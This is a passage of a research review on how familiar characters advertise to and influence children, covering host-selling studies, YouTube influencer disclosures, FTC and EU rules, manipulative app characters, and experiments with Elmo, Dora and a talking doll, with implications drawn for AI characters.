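The children in Kunkel's study watched one cartoon and one commercial, then answered questions immediately afterward. Wilcox and colleagues report that children can come to prefer a product after a single exposure, and that repeated exposure strengthens the preference. The study may therefore not have captured much of the effect of a season of host-selling. But interviewing children right after the commercial measures their desire for the product when it is freshest, days before they are next in a supermarket.

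The interviewers also knew which version each child had seen, and they asked several questions about the commercial before asking about the cereal. Each combination of age and version had only 34 to 41 children, so a few different answers could have changed some of the results.

The persuasion measures recorded how much children said they would like the cereal, whether they would ask for it and which box they preferred, but not whether anyone bought it. These wishes still matter, since Wilcox and colleagues found that children's requests influence what parents buy. *Advertising to kids, not adults, drives sugary cereal sales* (Godoy, 2025) reports on the first study to link children's and adults' separate exposure to food advertising with what households later bought. In that study, advertising to children led to larger purchases of sugary cereal. The study covered advertising as a whole,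 so it cannot show what a familiar character adds.

Three experiments are weak support for a rule, though Miller and Busch (1979) and Hoy, Young and Mowen (1986) also tested host-selling. The results are harder to apply to AI characters because Fred could not respond to the child watching him. Kunkel also did not measure how attached each child was to the characters, so his data cannot show whether the most attached children were the most easily persuaded.

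### Confusion is the better-supported reason

The ban on host-selling, which restricts when a character may advertise, is better supported by evidence that children confuse the commercial with the show than by evidence that the show makes them want the product more. Kunkel found that a character's commercial was harder to recognize when it aired with the character's own show, and Wilson and Weiss found the same for the youngest girls with a toy's cartoon. Atkin found no such effect, but that result is the least reliable of the three on this point. On whether the show makes children want the product more, one study found that it did, one found this only for older children, and one found no effect.

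The objection that host-selling confuses children is about fairness, because nobody has shown that the confused children were more persuaded. A commercial that blends into the story violates the separation principle whether or not it increases sales. A regulator could also try clearer announcements. In an experiment by Ballard-Campbell (1983), a red stop sign and a voice telling children to get ready for a commercial raised correct answers among four-year-old boys from 55% with the usual network separator to 76%. Kunkel thought a more distinctive separator might also help with host-selling, especially if it did not feature the show's own characters.

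Confusion about where the show ends is a narrower problem than not understanding the purpose of advertising. In Kunkel's experiment, host-selling did not measurably worsen children's understanding of that purpose, because most of them understood it poorly with or without host-selling. This is a reason to limit advertising aimed at young children, whoever presents it. Wilcox and colleagues, including Kunkel, recommended restricting television advertising in programs watched mainly by children eight or younger.

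Appeal also has a real effect, but the better evidence for it comes from endorsement, which works without a surrounding show and even when older children are skeptical of the endorser. The American rule allows a character to advertise during other programs, so a rule aimed at appeal would have to go further and bar the character from pitching to children at all. An AI character might satisfy a rule against confusion by making a clear break and a plain announcement before it recommends a toy, but a rule against appeal would prohibit the recommendation.

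## Video hosts and app characters that sell outside broadcast rules

The American host-selling rule covers television, so a cartoon bear who may not advertise cereal during his own show can advertise it in an online video or a game. According to a post on an LSE blog, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has no authority over internet content. Online advertising to children falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The FTC relies largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

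### Complaints about YouTube Kids and Ryan ToysReview

In April 2015 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the FTC to apply the old television principles to YouTube Kids, Google's video app for young children (Institute for Public Representation, *Request for Investigation into Google's Unfair and Deceptive Practices*, 2015). According to Next TV's *Children's Advocates Complain to FTC About YouTube Kids App*, the groups said the app mixed advertising with programming in ways that deceived young children. They also called its branded channels for McDonald's, Barbie and other companies "little more than program-length commercials", using the term in its older sense of a program that is itself an advertisement.

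The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay, pointed out that Google claimed to refuse food advertising while McDonald's had a channel that included Happy Meal commercials. Kunkel, who had tested host-selling in the 1980s, helped draft the complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *YouTube Kids app exposes children to too many ads, some groups say* (2015) quotes him calling YouTube Kids the most "hyper-commercialized" children's medium he had ever seen.

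The law firm Mintz (2015) objected that the same argument would threaten every free, ad-funded video service, including network television, and would face significant First Amendment hurdles. But network television had operated under limits based on that argument for decades, although American courts allow more regulation of broadcasting than of the internet.

Google then changed the app. In November 2015 the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy told the FTC that the changes did not alter their conclusions. According to Fairplay's *Advocates To FTC* (2015), they also asked the agency to look into food and toy companies, influencer marketing firms and the makers of "unboxing" videos, in which someone opens and tries a new product. The FTC had planned a review in the spring, but no public ruling on the complaint seems to have followed.

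In a 2019 letter to the FTC, *Ryan ToysReview's deceptive native advertising*, the watchdog group Truth in Advertising accused the YouTube channel Ryan ToysReview of deceptively promoting products to millions of children. On the channel, seven-year-old Ryan Kaji played with toys for more than 21 million subscribers. The group had reviewed every video posted from January to July that year. KING 5 reported that nearly 90% included a product recommended for children under five and that only some of the videos were sponsored.

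The Children's Advertising Review Unit, an industry body, had already examined the channel in 2017. BBB National Programs' *CARU Examines YouTube Channel 'Ryan Toys Review,' Recommends More Prominent Disclosures* explains that Ryan showed the same excitement about a toy whether or not anyone had paid for the video, so a child could not tell which videos were sponsored. The unit recommended a spoken announcement at the start of each sponsored video. According to Manatt's *TINA Not Playing Around With YouTube Kidfluencer*, Truth in Advertising said the channel had not consistently complied.

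The complaint became public the day YouTube announced a settlement with the FTC, according to Tubefilter's *Watchdog Group Files FTC Complaint Against Ryan ToysReview For Improper Ad Disclosures* (2019). But that settlement was about children's privacy, and the FTC does not appear to have published a decision on Ryan's videos.

### What labels change

A spoken or written label is the obvious remedy when viewers can't tell that a host is being paid. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020), in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, tested a written label on 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. The children watched a three-and-a-half-minute video in which Enzo Knol, a YouTuber with more than two million followers, cooked fish sticks and repeatedly called them healthy. For about half the children, the video opened with a ten-second notice, in white text on a black screen, that the brand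 was paying Knol to advertise.

Of the 58 children who saw the label, only 28 could correctly report afterward what it said. The researchers therefore compared three groups.

| Measure | No label | Saw label, did not recall it | Saw label and recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized advertising (1 to 6) | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood that the video was meant to sell (1 to 6) | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
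| Remembered the brand | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| Liked the brand (1 to 6) | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted fish sticks for dinner that day (1 to 6) | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

Children who remembered the label knew much more about what they were watching, but they liked the brand and wanted the fish sticks about as much as the other children did. They were also far more likely to remember the brand, which advertisers want.

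Boerman and van Reijmersdal looked for effects hidden in these averages. Children who better understood that the video was meant to sell wanted the fish sticks less, and the researchers estimated that remembering the label lowered desire by 0.70 points through this understanding. But the overall difference was only 0.27 points, which could easily be chance. It was smaller partly because children who better understood that the video was meant to persuade, as distinct from sell, tended to want the fish sticks slightly more.

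The study's most relevant result for AI characters is that the label had less effect on children's opinion of the brand when they had a stronger bond with Knol, which the researchers measured with questions such as whether the child wanted to be like him. Among children with a weak bond, the label made them understand that the video was selling something, which lowered their opinion of the brand by about one point. The drop was about 0.6 points for children with a moderate bond and close to zero for those with a strong bond, who could see that Knol was selling and think no less of the product.

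This evidence is suggestive at best. About 60% of the children never or almost never watched Knol's videos, and the "strong" bond was a score of only 4 out of 6. The children who remembered the label were not a random group and may have been more attentive than the rest. Comparing everyone who saw the label with everyone who didn't gave similar but weaker results. The bond also made no detectable difference to whether children wanted the fish sticks.

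In interviews about food marketing on YouTube, reported in *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, children were less skeptical of marketing by YouTubers they felt they knew well. One ten-year-old girl preferred YouTubers because "with adverts you don't know who's doing it".

A much larger experiment with teenagers also found that labels helped them recognize advertising but had little effect on their intention to buy. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, showed 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18 a social media post about bringing alcohol-free Heineken to a birthday party. Without a label, 65% recognized the post as an advertisement. Hashtags at the end raised this to 69%, and an opening sentence naming the sponsor, together with a brand tag and hashtags, raised it to 80%. Intention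 to buy was almost identical in the three groups, at 1.96, 2.00 and 1.99 on a four-point scale. With about a thousand students in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a sizable effect.

Labeling a video as advertising can increase its effect on children. *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?* (De Veirman, Hudders and Nelson, 2019) describes an experiment with 151 children aged 9 to 11 who watched YouTubers promote either an unhealthy snack or a product that wasn't food. Afterward the children could eat the snack. Those who had seen it promoted with an advertising label ate 41% more of it than children in the comparison group. The researchers found no such increase among children who saw the promotion without a label. One possible explanation is that the label drew attention to the snack.

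The best evidence for labels is *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues. Across 61 papers, labels made people more likely to recognize and resist sponsored content, and lowered their opinion of the brand. The analysis wasn't limited to children, who may be less able or less willing to discount what they hear. In a later presentation covering children, van Reijmersdal (2024) described the effects on persuasion as mixed, with decreases in some studies, no change in some and increases in others.

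The wording of a label matters too. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* compared a label stating that an influencer was paid to promote Fanta with one that added "to make you like Fanta". According to the FTC's later summary, 12- to 14-year-olds understood the persuasive intent better with the longer version. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, warning children that an advertisement was trying to manipulate them reduced their desire for the product, while warning them that it was commercial did not. The manipulation warning worked by making children distrust the advertisement, so a company is unlikely to volunteer one about its own character.

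### Why recognizing an advertisement may not weaken it

A label protects a child only if she notices it, understands what the payment implies, and stops to discount what she is hearing. That last step takes effort and interrupts the video or game she is enjoying. At the FTC's 2022 workshop on advertising to children, the researcher Jennifer Harris calculated that a teenager who sees 1,200 advertising messages a day would spend almost two hours a day resisting them if each one took five seconds.

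A child also needs a reason to discount the message. Knowing that a stranger is being paid is a reason to doubt him, but a child may trust a favorite YouTuber to recommend only things he likes. Van Reijmersdal suggests that some children may even welcome the deal because the sponsor is supporting their favorite influencer, in which case knowing about the payment would help the brand.

Some of an advertisement's effect doesn't depend on an argument that the child could reject. If she sees a snack whenever she is having fun with a host she likes, she may come to like the snack too, even if she knows the host is paid to show it. This would help explain why Packer and colleagues found that greater understanding of advertising made no difference to children's attitudes in five of the seven studies that tested for it. It also fits the television experiment in which a racing driver made older boys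 want a toy car despite their skepticism.

### The FTC's advice

*Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023), an FTC staff paper that followed the 2022 workshop, uses "blurred" advertising to mean advertising that blends into the surrounding content, such as a paid recommendation in a video or a branded area in a game. The staff's first recommendation was not to use such advertising.

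The staff wanted advertisers to separate promotion from content much as television does, with a blank screen before and after, a pause in the music or, where possible, a different host. This last suggestion comes close to a host-selling rule, but the staff offered it as one technique among several. For companies that still blur promotion and content, they recommended spoken and written labels, given when the product appears and in words a child understands. In their example, the presenter names the company that paid and tells children that the company hopes they will consider buying the product.

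They also recommended a standard icon, lessons for children and parents, and platform rules requiring creators to declare advertising so that parents could block it. They thought none of these measures was enough alone, and that labels were unlikely to work for younger children. They cited a study in which fewer than half of children aged 5 to 11 could identify an influencer advertisement or unboxing video as advertising.

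In the paper, the staff warned that children who think of an avatar or virtual agent as a friend may be less critical of its attempts to persuade them, and that artificial intelligence could "supercharge" such bonds. They also noted that parents and regulators have trouble checking advertisements that only a few people see. A recommendation composed for one child in a private conversation would be even harder to check.

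Industry groups told the workshop that advertising pays for free children's content and that restrictions would lead to less free content or more subscriptions. Some participants thought the harms were speculative, since parents control most purchases. The possible loss of free content is a fair concern, but it applies less to separating advertisements from content than to banning them, because companies could still sell the separated advertisements.

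The FTC's commissioners voted unanimously to release the staff paper. Fairplay (2023) called its advice to separate advertising from content a major shift for the agency, but the Toy Association's *FTC Releases Staff Recommendations on 'Stealth Advertising'* (2023) pointed out that the recommendations enacted no new policy. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring them, although the FTC can bring a case under Section 5 if the advertising itself is deceptive or unfair. The staff also acknowledged that the First Amendment limits what the agency can do about a speaker with no commercial purpose, so their advice offers little protection against a character that pushes opinions.

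### Characters that cry, taunt and plead

Separation and labels address hidden advertising, but many children's apps sell openly, through a character's feelings. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children*, Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues (2022) studied 160 American children aged three to five who had their own phone or tablet. They identified the apps each child used longest, up to three per child and 133 in all, and trained two adults to play each app for 10 to 15 minutes and record its methods.

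In 33 of the apps (25%), a character pressed the player to keep playing or disapproved when the player stopped. When the player declined the next level in *My Talking Tom 2*, a talking cat asked, "Do you want to give up?" *Blockcraft 3D* sent notifications saying "people are protesting your absence!" In 25 apps (19%), a character or narrator pushed purchases. The title character of *Kick the Buddy* told players on the store page, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" In *Todo Math*, a character had a large tear in its eye while the screen offered a free trial of the paid version.

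These apps reached more children than the percentages suggest. For about 71% of the children, at least one of their most-used apps had a character who pressed them to keep playing, and for 66%, at least one had a character who promoted purchases. A few very popular apps probably account for much of this reach. The researchers also mention YouTube Kids characters who promoted their own branded products.

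A developer scripts the character to act unhappy at moments when the child might leave or decline to pay, such as a pause, the end of a level or a visit to the store page. A four-year-old who believes the character has feelings sees an unhappy friend, and the quickest way to cheer the friend up is to keep playing or ask a parent to pay. The technique requires little conversation, since every player gets the same line.

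Radesky and colleagues recorded what the apps did, not how children responded, so the study doesn't show how often a character's tears lead to a purchase or a longer session. Choosing each child's longest-used apps may also have made manipulative designs look more common than they are in children's apps generally. Developers can do without these designs, since apps from PBS Kids, the American public broadcaster's children's service, had none apart from autoplay. Counting all kinds of manipulative features, free apps had a median of three and paid apps had one, which suggests that how an app makes money matters.

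The 2022 study found kinds of pressure from advertisements that Meyer and colleagues (2019) had not found in their earlier analysis of advertising in young children's apps. Some advertisements made the child interact before she could close them, and some had a close button that led to the app store. In 24 apps (18%), an advertisement appeared just as the player declined a purchase or tried to return to the home screen.

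### The European ban on urging children to buy

An "advertisement" label would do little about the tear in *Todo Math*, because the pressure doesn't depend on hiding the sale. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive addresses such pressure more directly. Since 2005 it has banned advertisements that directly urge children to buy the product or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. The ban applies in all circumstances, so labeling the advertisement is no defense and an authority doesn't have to show that a child was confused.

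The apps that Radesky and colleagues studied show what such a ban would cover. "Buy something!" is a direct appeal to buy, though the maker of *Kick the Buddy* might argue that it wasn't addressing children. The narrator of *ABC Animals* told children that they could play with more animals "for a tiny fee! Ask your parents!", which seems to be the kind of appeal for parents' money that the ban is meant to stop. But a character's tear and the talking cat's taunt would probably be allowed, because neither tells children to buy anything. The ban is easy to enforce because an official only has to read the character's lines, but that also means a company can avoid it by having the character hint or look sad.

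On November 11, 2026, the European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposed Digital Fairness Act that would replace the directive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The proposal keeps the substance of the old rules and adds specific duties for influencers. They could not directly urge minors to buy or to pester their parents, and they would have to label each promotion as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration".

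The Act would also prohibit online interfaces whose design is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This could cover the tearful character that the narrower ban misses, but officials would have to judge whether a design is manipulative, which is harder than finding the word "buy" in a script. In games aimed at minors or known to attract them, virtual currencies would be off until a parent approved them. In the largest cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

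Critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) say the proposal doesn't go far enough. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law enters into force.

It is uncertain how well the EU Digital Fairness Act would cover AI characters. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves the Act's protection of consumers in relation to AI agents for later analysis. The influencer rules apply to traders who use their own popularity to promote products in exchange for payment. A toy company whose talking dragon recommends the company's own dolls may not fit that definition, because nobody pays the company for the recommendation and the dragon isn't a trader.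 The older ban on urging children to buy has no such gap, provided the final law keeps it for all advertisers.

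## Elmo and other familiar characters: what a bond changes in learning and choice

App developers use children's affection for characters to sell things and prolong play, but teachers and health campaigners would like to use it too. Sandra Calvert, a psychologist who directs the Children's Digital Media Center at Georgetown University, has studied how characters can teach toddlers early mathematics. In BOLD's *Children's favorite media characters as teachers*, she describes trying to use characters' popularity to teach children well, and notes that the same characters bring toys, foods and messages into children's lives.

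### How researchers measure a bond

A toddler can't describe her feelings about Elmo, the red puppet from *Sesame Street*, so researchers have to infer them. Some ask parents, whose answers show only what the parents believe about their child. Calvert's group also watched the toddlers, noting whether they smiled at a character, said its name or took care of a toy version of it.

By four or five, children can answer simple questions about a character they know. Williams-Gant, Harden and Corriveau (2024), in *The influence of entertainment and brand characters on children's object preferences*, asked 66 children 17 such questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Television characters who speak to the audience, such as Elmo, averaged 0.74, and film characters, such as Elsa from *Frozen*, averaged 0.61. The mascots of M&M's and Goldfish crackers averaged 0.67, although children know them only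 from advertisements and packages. Either children can bond with a mascot about as strongly as with a film character, or the questions measure a general fondness for cartoons. Young children also tend to say yes to adults' questions, which could have raised all three scores.

### Toddlers and the nesting cups

Toddlers usually learn less from a demonstration on a screen than from a live one. Lauricella, Gola and Calvert (2011) tested whether a familiar character could help. They randomly assigned 48 toddlers aged 21 months to three groups. One group watched a video of an Elmo puppet nesting cups, another watched an unfamiliar puppet do it, and the third saw no video. The task tests seriation, or putting things in order of size, an early step in mathematical thinking. The two four-minute videos used the same actions, instructions and Elmo-like voice, according to NBC4 Washington's *E is for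 Early Education*.

The toddlers who had watched Elmo did better with the cups than either of the other groups. In Children's Digital Media Center's *Toddlers Learn Early Math Skill from Elmo* (2012), Calvert attributed this to hearing the message from a trusted "friend". Lauricella suggested that toddlers who already know Elmo don't have to work out who he is, so they have more attention left for the cups. If Lauricella is right, any character would work once the child had seen it often enough. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Elmo was both familiar and loved.

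Gola and colleagues (2013) therefore started with a character the toddlers didn't know. One group watched its videos and played with it from the age of 18 months to 21 months, then watched it demonstrate the cups. A second group saw only the demonstration, and a third saw nothing. Only the toddlers who had spent three months with the character did significantly better than the third group. Among them, those who had nurtured the character during play scored higher.

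The nurturing result is suggestive, but toddlers who nurture a toy may simply be more advanced for their age. One of the play sessions also took place after the cup test. The toddlers with three months' exposure joined the study at 18 months old and the others at 21 months, so the earlier group may have been more at ease with the researchers.

A later experiment from the same laboratory better tests whether familiarity is enough. The Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed STEM Studies* describes two groups of toddlers who each spent three months with an interactive character that was new to them. The researchers personalized the character to the child in one group only. At 21 months, the toddlers with the personalized character did significantly better on the seriation task than a control group that saw no demonstration, while those with the ordinary character did not. The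 toddlers with the personalized character also became more nurturing toward it over time, and the more nurturing toddlers did better on the task.

Since both groups had known their character for three months, familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the result. A bond probably helps, though a personalized character might also hold a toddler's attention better for other reasons. The study had only 48 toddlers, including the control group, and all three experiments came from one laboratory and used the same kind of task. They tested whether toddlers could copy a demonstration, so they don't show that toddlers would do better at mathematics in school.

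The personalization result matters for AI toys because any toy that stores a child's name and interests can personalize itself to that child.

### Whom preschoolers believe

Older children can also judge whether a character is knowledgeable. Sherkat, writing for the University of California, reports a study by Rebekah Richert and colleagues in which children learned more from educational television if they believed the character knew the subject. The children also needed a reminder to apply what they had seen when solving a problem.

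In *How familiar characters influence children's judgments about information and products*, Danovitch and Mills (2014) tested how much four-year-olds trust a favorite character. In the first experiment, 41 children chose a favorite among Dora the Explorer, Nemo, Blue and Bob the Builder, then met a similar-looking character they had never seen. When asked which character could answer a question about a made-up activity, 31 chose their favorite. When the two characters disagreed about invented things, such as the size of "zazz flowers", the children sided with their favorite about two-thirds of the time.

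For about half the children, the favorite then made obvious mistakes, such as saying that grass is blue. The children rejected these claims. On new questions, they sided with the favorite only about half the time, but they did not start to prefer the character who had been right.

In the second experiment, which used opinions, 22 children heard their favorite character say things such as that birthday parties are boring. Most of them disagreed, but when the researchers asked who had been better at answering the questions, 14 named the favorite. In the first experiment, where the mistakes were factual, only one child in the equivalent group got this question wrong. The study is small, but it suggests that a child may still think well of a favorite character's judgment even when she disagrees with its opinions, which is a reason for caution about letting AI characters volunteer opinions.

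Williams-Gant and colleagues did not find the same trust ten years later. Only 36 of the 66 children in their study would ask the familiar character for an answer, and the children sided with it in 56% of disagreements, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. The strength of the child's bond with the character made no detectable difference.

The researchers suggest that children in the 2014 study trusted the familiar character because they had already heard it make statements they agreed with. But Danovitch and Mills also found greater trust before children heard those statements. The two studies' results more likely differ because the later study let children choose between only two characters, so many may not have chosen a real favorite. Children also sided with the more positive statement 80% of the time, whoever made it, so the character could have had little effect on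 their answers.

Trust in characters also seems to weaken with age when a better source is available. The University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* describes an experiment in which 120 preschoolers heard conflicting information about unusual fruits from a woman introduced as a fruit expert and from a character such as Mickey Mouse. Three-year-olds believed the character, but four- and five-year-olds trusted the expert if they were convinced she knew more.

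### Wanting the broken comb

Danovitch and Mills also asked the four-year-olds to choose between pairs of objects in a store, such as an undamaged comb and one with broken teeth. The damaged object had a sticker of the child's favorite character. In the first experiment, the children chose the damaged object 67% of the time, while a comparison group that saw the same objects without stickers chose it less than 2% of the time. In the second experiment, children chose the damaged objects 49% of the time. They chose objects that no longer worked, such as a bucket with a large hole, 32% of the time.

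Children who trusted the character more were no more likely to choose its damaged objects. Hearing the character say that grass is blue also made children no less likely to choose the comb. The sticker therefore seems to work mainly by making the object more attractive, which doesn't require the child to believe anything the character says.

Williams-Gant and colleagues also found that a character made children more willing to take a damaged object, although their paper gives inconsistent figures for how often. But in 77% of choices, the children said people would pay more for the undamaged one. In a 2023 experiment by Vanderbilt and Andreason that they describe, three- and four-year-olds preferred to take home the damaged object with the character but chose a working one when they had a job to do. Asking a child what she would use something for may therefore help more than telling her the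 character is trying to sell it.

### Characters on food

In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences* (2010), Roberto, Baik and colleagues tested 40 children aged about four to six. Each child got three pairs of identical foods in identical packages, except that one package in each pair had a sticker of Scooby-Doo, Dora or Shrek. The children tasted both foods in each pair, said whether one tasted better, and chose one for a snack.

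| Food | Better with character | Tasted the same | Better without character | Chose the character's package as a snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham crackers | 55% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| Gummy fruit snacks | 52.5% | 37.5% | 10% | 85% |
| Baby carrots | 50% | 25% | 25% | 72.5% |

The stickers worked for all three foods, though the taste difference for carrots narrowly missed statistical significance. Roberto and colleagues concluded that characters have the strongest influence on less nutritious foods. The gap is suggestive, but only six more children chose the crackers with the character than chose the carrots with the character, and the researchers tested each food separately. They also point out that children are used to seeing characters on crackers and gummies but not on vegetables. The experimenter knew the hypothesis and which package had the sticker, so may have unintentionally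 influenced the children's answers.

Children's taste preferences had no detectable relation to whether they liked the character or could name it. This may be because nearly all of them knew and liked most of the characters, though only 60% could name Shrek. But other experiments also suggest that a character can influence children's choices without a bond. *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in Uruguay in which children aged 6 to 12 more often chose cake and yogurt when the label showed an invented bear or dinosaur they had never seen before.

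When the researchers combined five studies of unhealthy food, a character on the package raised taste ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They found little evidence on how much children ate or what families bought. Some studies found no such effect. In one, Scooby-Doo on a cookie package did not change how much 130 children liked the cookies or how many they ate. In another, children aged six to nine chose less healthy foods more often when the package had no character.

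A character's actions may matter more than its picture. Packer and colleagues also describe an Austrian experiment in which 363 children aged 6 to 15 watched a seven-minute clip from a Smurfs film. Children were more likely to choose M&M's afterward if the candy had appeared in the clip, and more likely still if a character had interacted with it. Age did not affect their choices. An AI character that talks about a snack is more like a Smurf handling candy than a sticker on a package, although the children in this experiment couldn't talk to the Smurfs.

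### Broccoli against chocolate

The best-known result in favor of using characters to benefit children comes from Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit that makes *Sesame Street*. According to Roberto and colleagues, 78% of children chose a chocolate bar over broccoli when neither had a sticker, but half chose the broccoli when it had an Elmo sticker. Sesame Workshop ran the study in-house and publicized it in 2005, when it announced a grant for further research.

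Kotler and colleagues (2012) found less encouraging results in further research with children aged two to six. In the first of two experiments, putting a favorite character on a healthy food did not significantly increase its appeal against a sugary or salty snack. Putting the character on the snack had a particularly strong effect when the healthy food had an unknown character or none. But the favorite character strongly influenced children's choices between two vegetables, two fruits or two grain products. In the second experiment, children were willing to try more pieces of a healthy food if a favorite character promoted it than if an unknown one did.

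Leonard and colleagues (2019) offer a convincing explanation in *Kids, Caregivers, and Cartoons*. They argue that children choose mainly by how much they like a food, so a character affects their choice only when they like both options about equally. In their experiments, a character influenced choices between two foods of the same kind but not between a healthy food and a treat. Packer and colleagues rated these experiments as having a high risk of bias, but the pattern matches what Kotler and colleagues found.

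This explanation helps show why characters are more useful to sellers than to parents. A cookie company mostly wants a child to choose its cookies over another brand's, and she probably likes both. A parent usually wants her to eat carrots when she would rather have a cookie. The same character can therefore help the company much more than the parent, even if the child is equally fond of it in both cases.

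A character can also weaken a health message. In a 2011 experiment reported by Food in Canada, researchers gave children cereal in boxes labeled either "Healthy Bits" or "Sugar Bits", with or without cartoon characters. Children liked the taste of Sugar Bits without characters less than the other versions. Adding characters removed that difference but didn't affect the ratings of Healthy Bits. The children seem to have had some preference for the healthy name, which the characters canceled out.

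Some advice on using characters to encourage healthy eating rests on unreliable research. Gatto, writing for a Cornell University center on child nutrition, told schools that stickers of characters such as Elmo had nearly doubled the number of children choosing apples. The sources for that advice included work by the Cornell researcher Brian Wansink. Boyland, Muc and colleagues (2025), in *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, excluded all of Wansink's papers from their review because journals had retracted fifteen of his studies over academic misconduct.

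Even without that work, there is reasonable evidence that characters can get children to try a vegetable or prefer one vegetable to another, but much less evidence that they can get children to give up a treat.

### A teacher who also sells

In 2007, the US Department of Health and Human Services used Shrek in several of its campaigns. Roberto and colleagues point out that his image also appeared that year on products from McDonald's, M&M's and Cheetos. Each organization controlled only its own use of Shrek, and none had to consider how the others were affecting children's diets. An AI character usually has a single operator, which could have the character teach children and sell to them on the same day.

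The steps that make a character a better teacher may also make it a better seller, even when its makers have good intentions. Gola and colleagues gave toddlers videos, a toy and three months to get to know a character, and a toy company would do much the same to build demand. None of these experiments tested whether a bond formed through lessons makes a child more likely to want what the character sells. But Dora, who teaches preschoolers on television, was the most common favorite in the experiment where children chose the broken comb.

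In UofL News' *Powerful force*, Danovitch warns parents that children trust characters even in advertisements, but adds that parents can use characters to encourage good habits. Parents who do this choose the habit themselves, whereas an AI character's operator chooses which habits the character encourages without being asked.

Teaching a skill also differs from steering a choice. The toddlers' task had a correct answer that any parent could check, and learning to nest cups harms no one. Advice about food is harder, since a suggestion to try carrots may be good for most children but wrong for one with an allergy or an eating disorder. On matters of opinion, there may be no agreed answer.

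Roberto and colleagues favored restricting characters on unhealthy food over putting more of them on vegetables, and later experiments mostly support that priority. The case for letting characters teach is stronger. Banning the same characters from selling need not weaken it, since Elmo helped toddlers with the cups without recommending anything to buy.

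## Talking dolls, robots and a responsive Dora in the laboratory

Toddlers learned to nest cups from Elmo even though he couldn't hear them. A character that answers might teach better, because it can correct a child's mistakes, but it might also sway the child more. Researchers began testing both possibilities before software could hold a conversation with a four-year-old. They often used the Wizard of Oz method, named after the man behind the curtain in the film. The child talks to a character or a robot, and a hidden researcher chooses its replies.

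### Dora asks what three and one make

Calvert, Putnam and colleagues (2020), in *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, used this method with Dora the Explorer. They ran three studies with 217 children from child-care centers around Washington, DC, nearly all aged four to six. The children played a game about adding one to a number, in which an on-screen Dora was shopping for her cousin's birthday party. Three balloons came down a conveyor belt into a bag, followed by one more, and Dora asked, "What does 3 and 1 make?" A hidden researcher listened and picked Dora's reply from a preset menu. If the child got the sum wrong, the balloons came down again more slowly, then one at a time with Dora counting along. If that failed too, Dora's monkey friend told her the answer.

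Before the game, the children pointed to smiley faces to answer four questions about Dora, including whether they believed what she told them. Their bond scores, based on these answers, averaged about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hardly any parents named Dora as their child's favorite character, so most of these children liked her but were not devoted to her.

Children with stronger bonds reached the right answer sooner. In the second and third studies, 57 children played with a responsive Dora. After the researchers adjusted for how much each child talked to Dora, those with the highest possible bond score took about 10 seconds per problem and those with the lowest took about 24.

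The bond may not have made the children faster. The researchers measured it but couldn't assign children to have a stronger or weaker one. They also didn't test the children's arithmetic before the game, although they left out those who got every problem right the first time. Children who are fond of Dora may have watched more of her programs or may just like this kind of game. In the second study, fondness for Dora came close to predicting speed in an analysis that included both children who played with her and the half who played a version without her. If the pattern held for the half who played without her, her teaching can't explain it, but Calvert and colleagues didn't report on that half separately.

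The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative. In the second study, 94 children played with either Dora or an unseen woman's voice, both of which responded to what the child said. The two groups were equally fast. Afterward a researcher asked the same sums using real stickers and crayons, and the children who had played with Dora averaged about half a problem more correct out of four.

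The third study compared two Doras, one who responded to the child and one who carried on regardless, as she would on television. With the responsive Dora, children answered more of the number questions (92% against 70%) and later solved about 0.7 more of the four problems with real objects. But the unresponsive Dora also never corrected a mistake or offered a second try, so her group got less practice. The study shows that children learn more from a character who tutors than from one who doesn't, but it can't isolate the effect of simply getting a reply.

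Dora also made small talk, asking children how old they were or what color of balloon they liked best. Whether children joined in the small talk made no detectable difference to their learning in any of the three studies. Calvert and colleagues describe a different result in Finkelstein (2018), where African American second and third graders' science reasoning improved more when an unfamiliar virtual child chatted in African American dialect before switching to standard English for the science. In *Socializing Artificial Intelligence*, a comment published in Issues in Science and Technology, the Dora team suggested that chat may matter less with a character whom children already know. If so, a company with a famous character would have little educational reason to ask a child personal questions, though the answers would still be useful for marketing.

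### A doll that approves of teasing

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested whether a talking doll could change what children consider acceptable. They used My Friend Cayla, a commercial doll that looks and sounds like a toddler, and controlled its speech from a phone.

Forty children aged 4 to 10 first sat alone with a tablet and judged whether five things were "OK" or "not OK". Two were moral questions about teasing and hitting another child, and three were about conventions, such as taking out a toy during snack time. Some children then played tic-tac-toe with the doll and others with an adult, and they answered the questions again after hearing their partner call each thing OK. A control group answered again without a partner.

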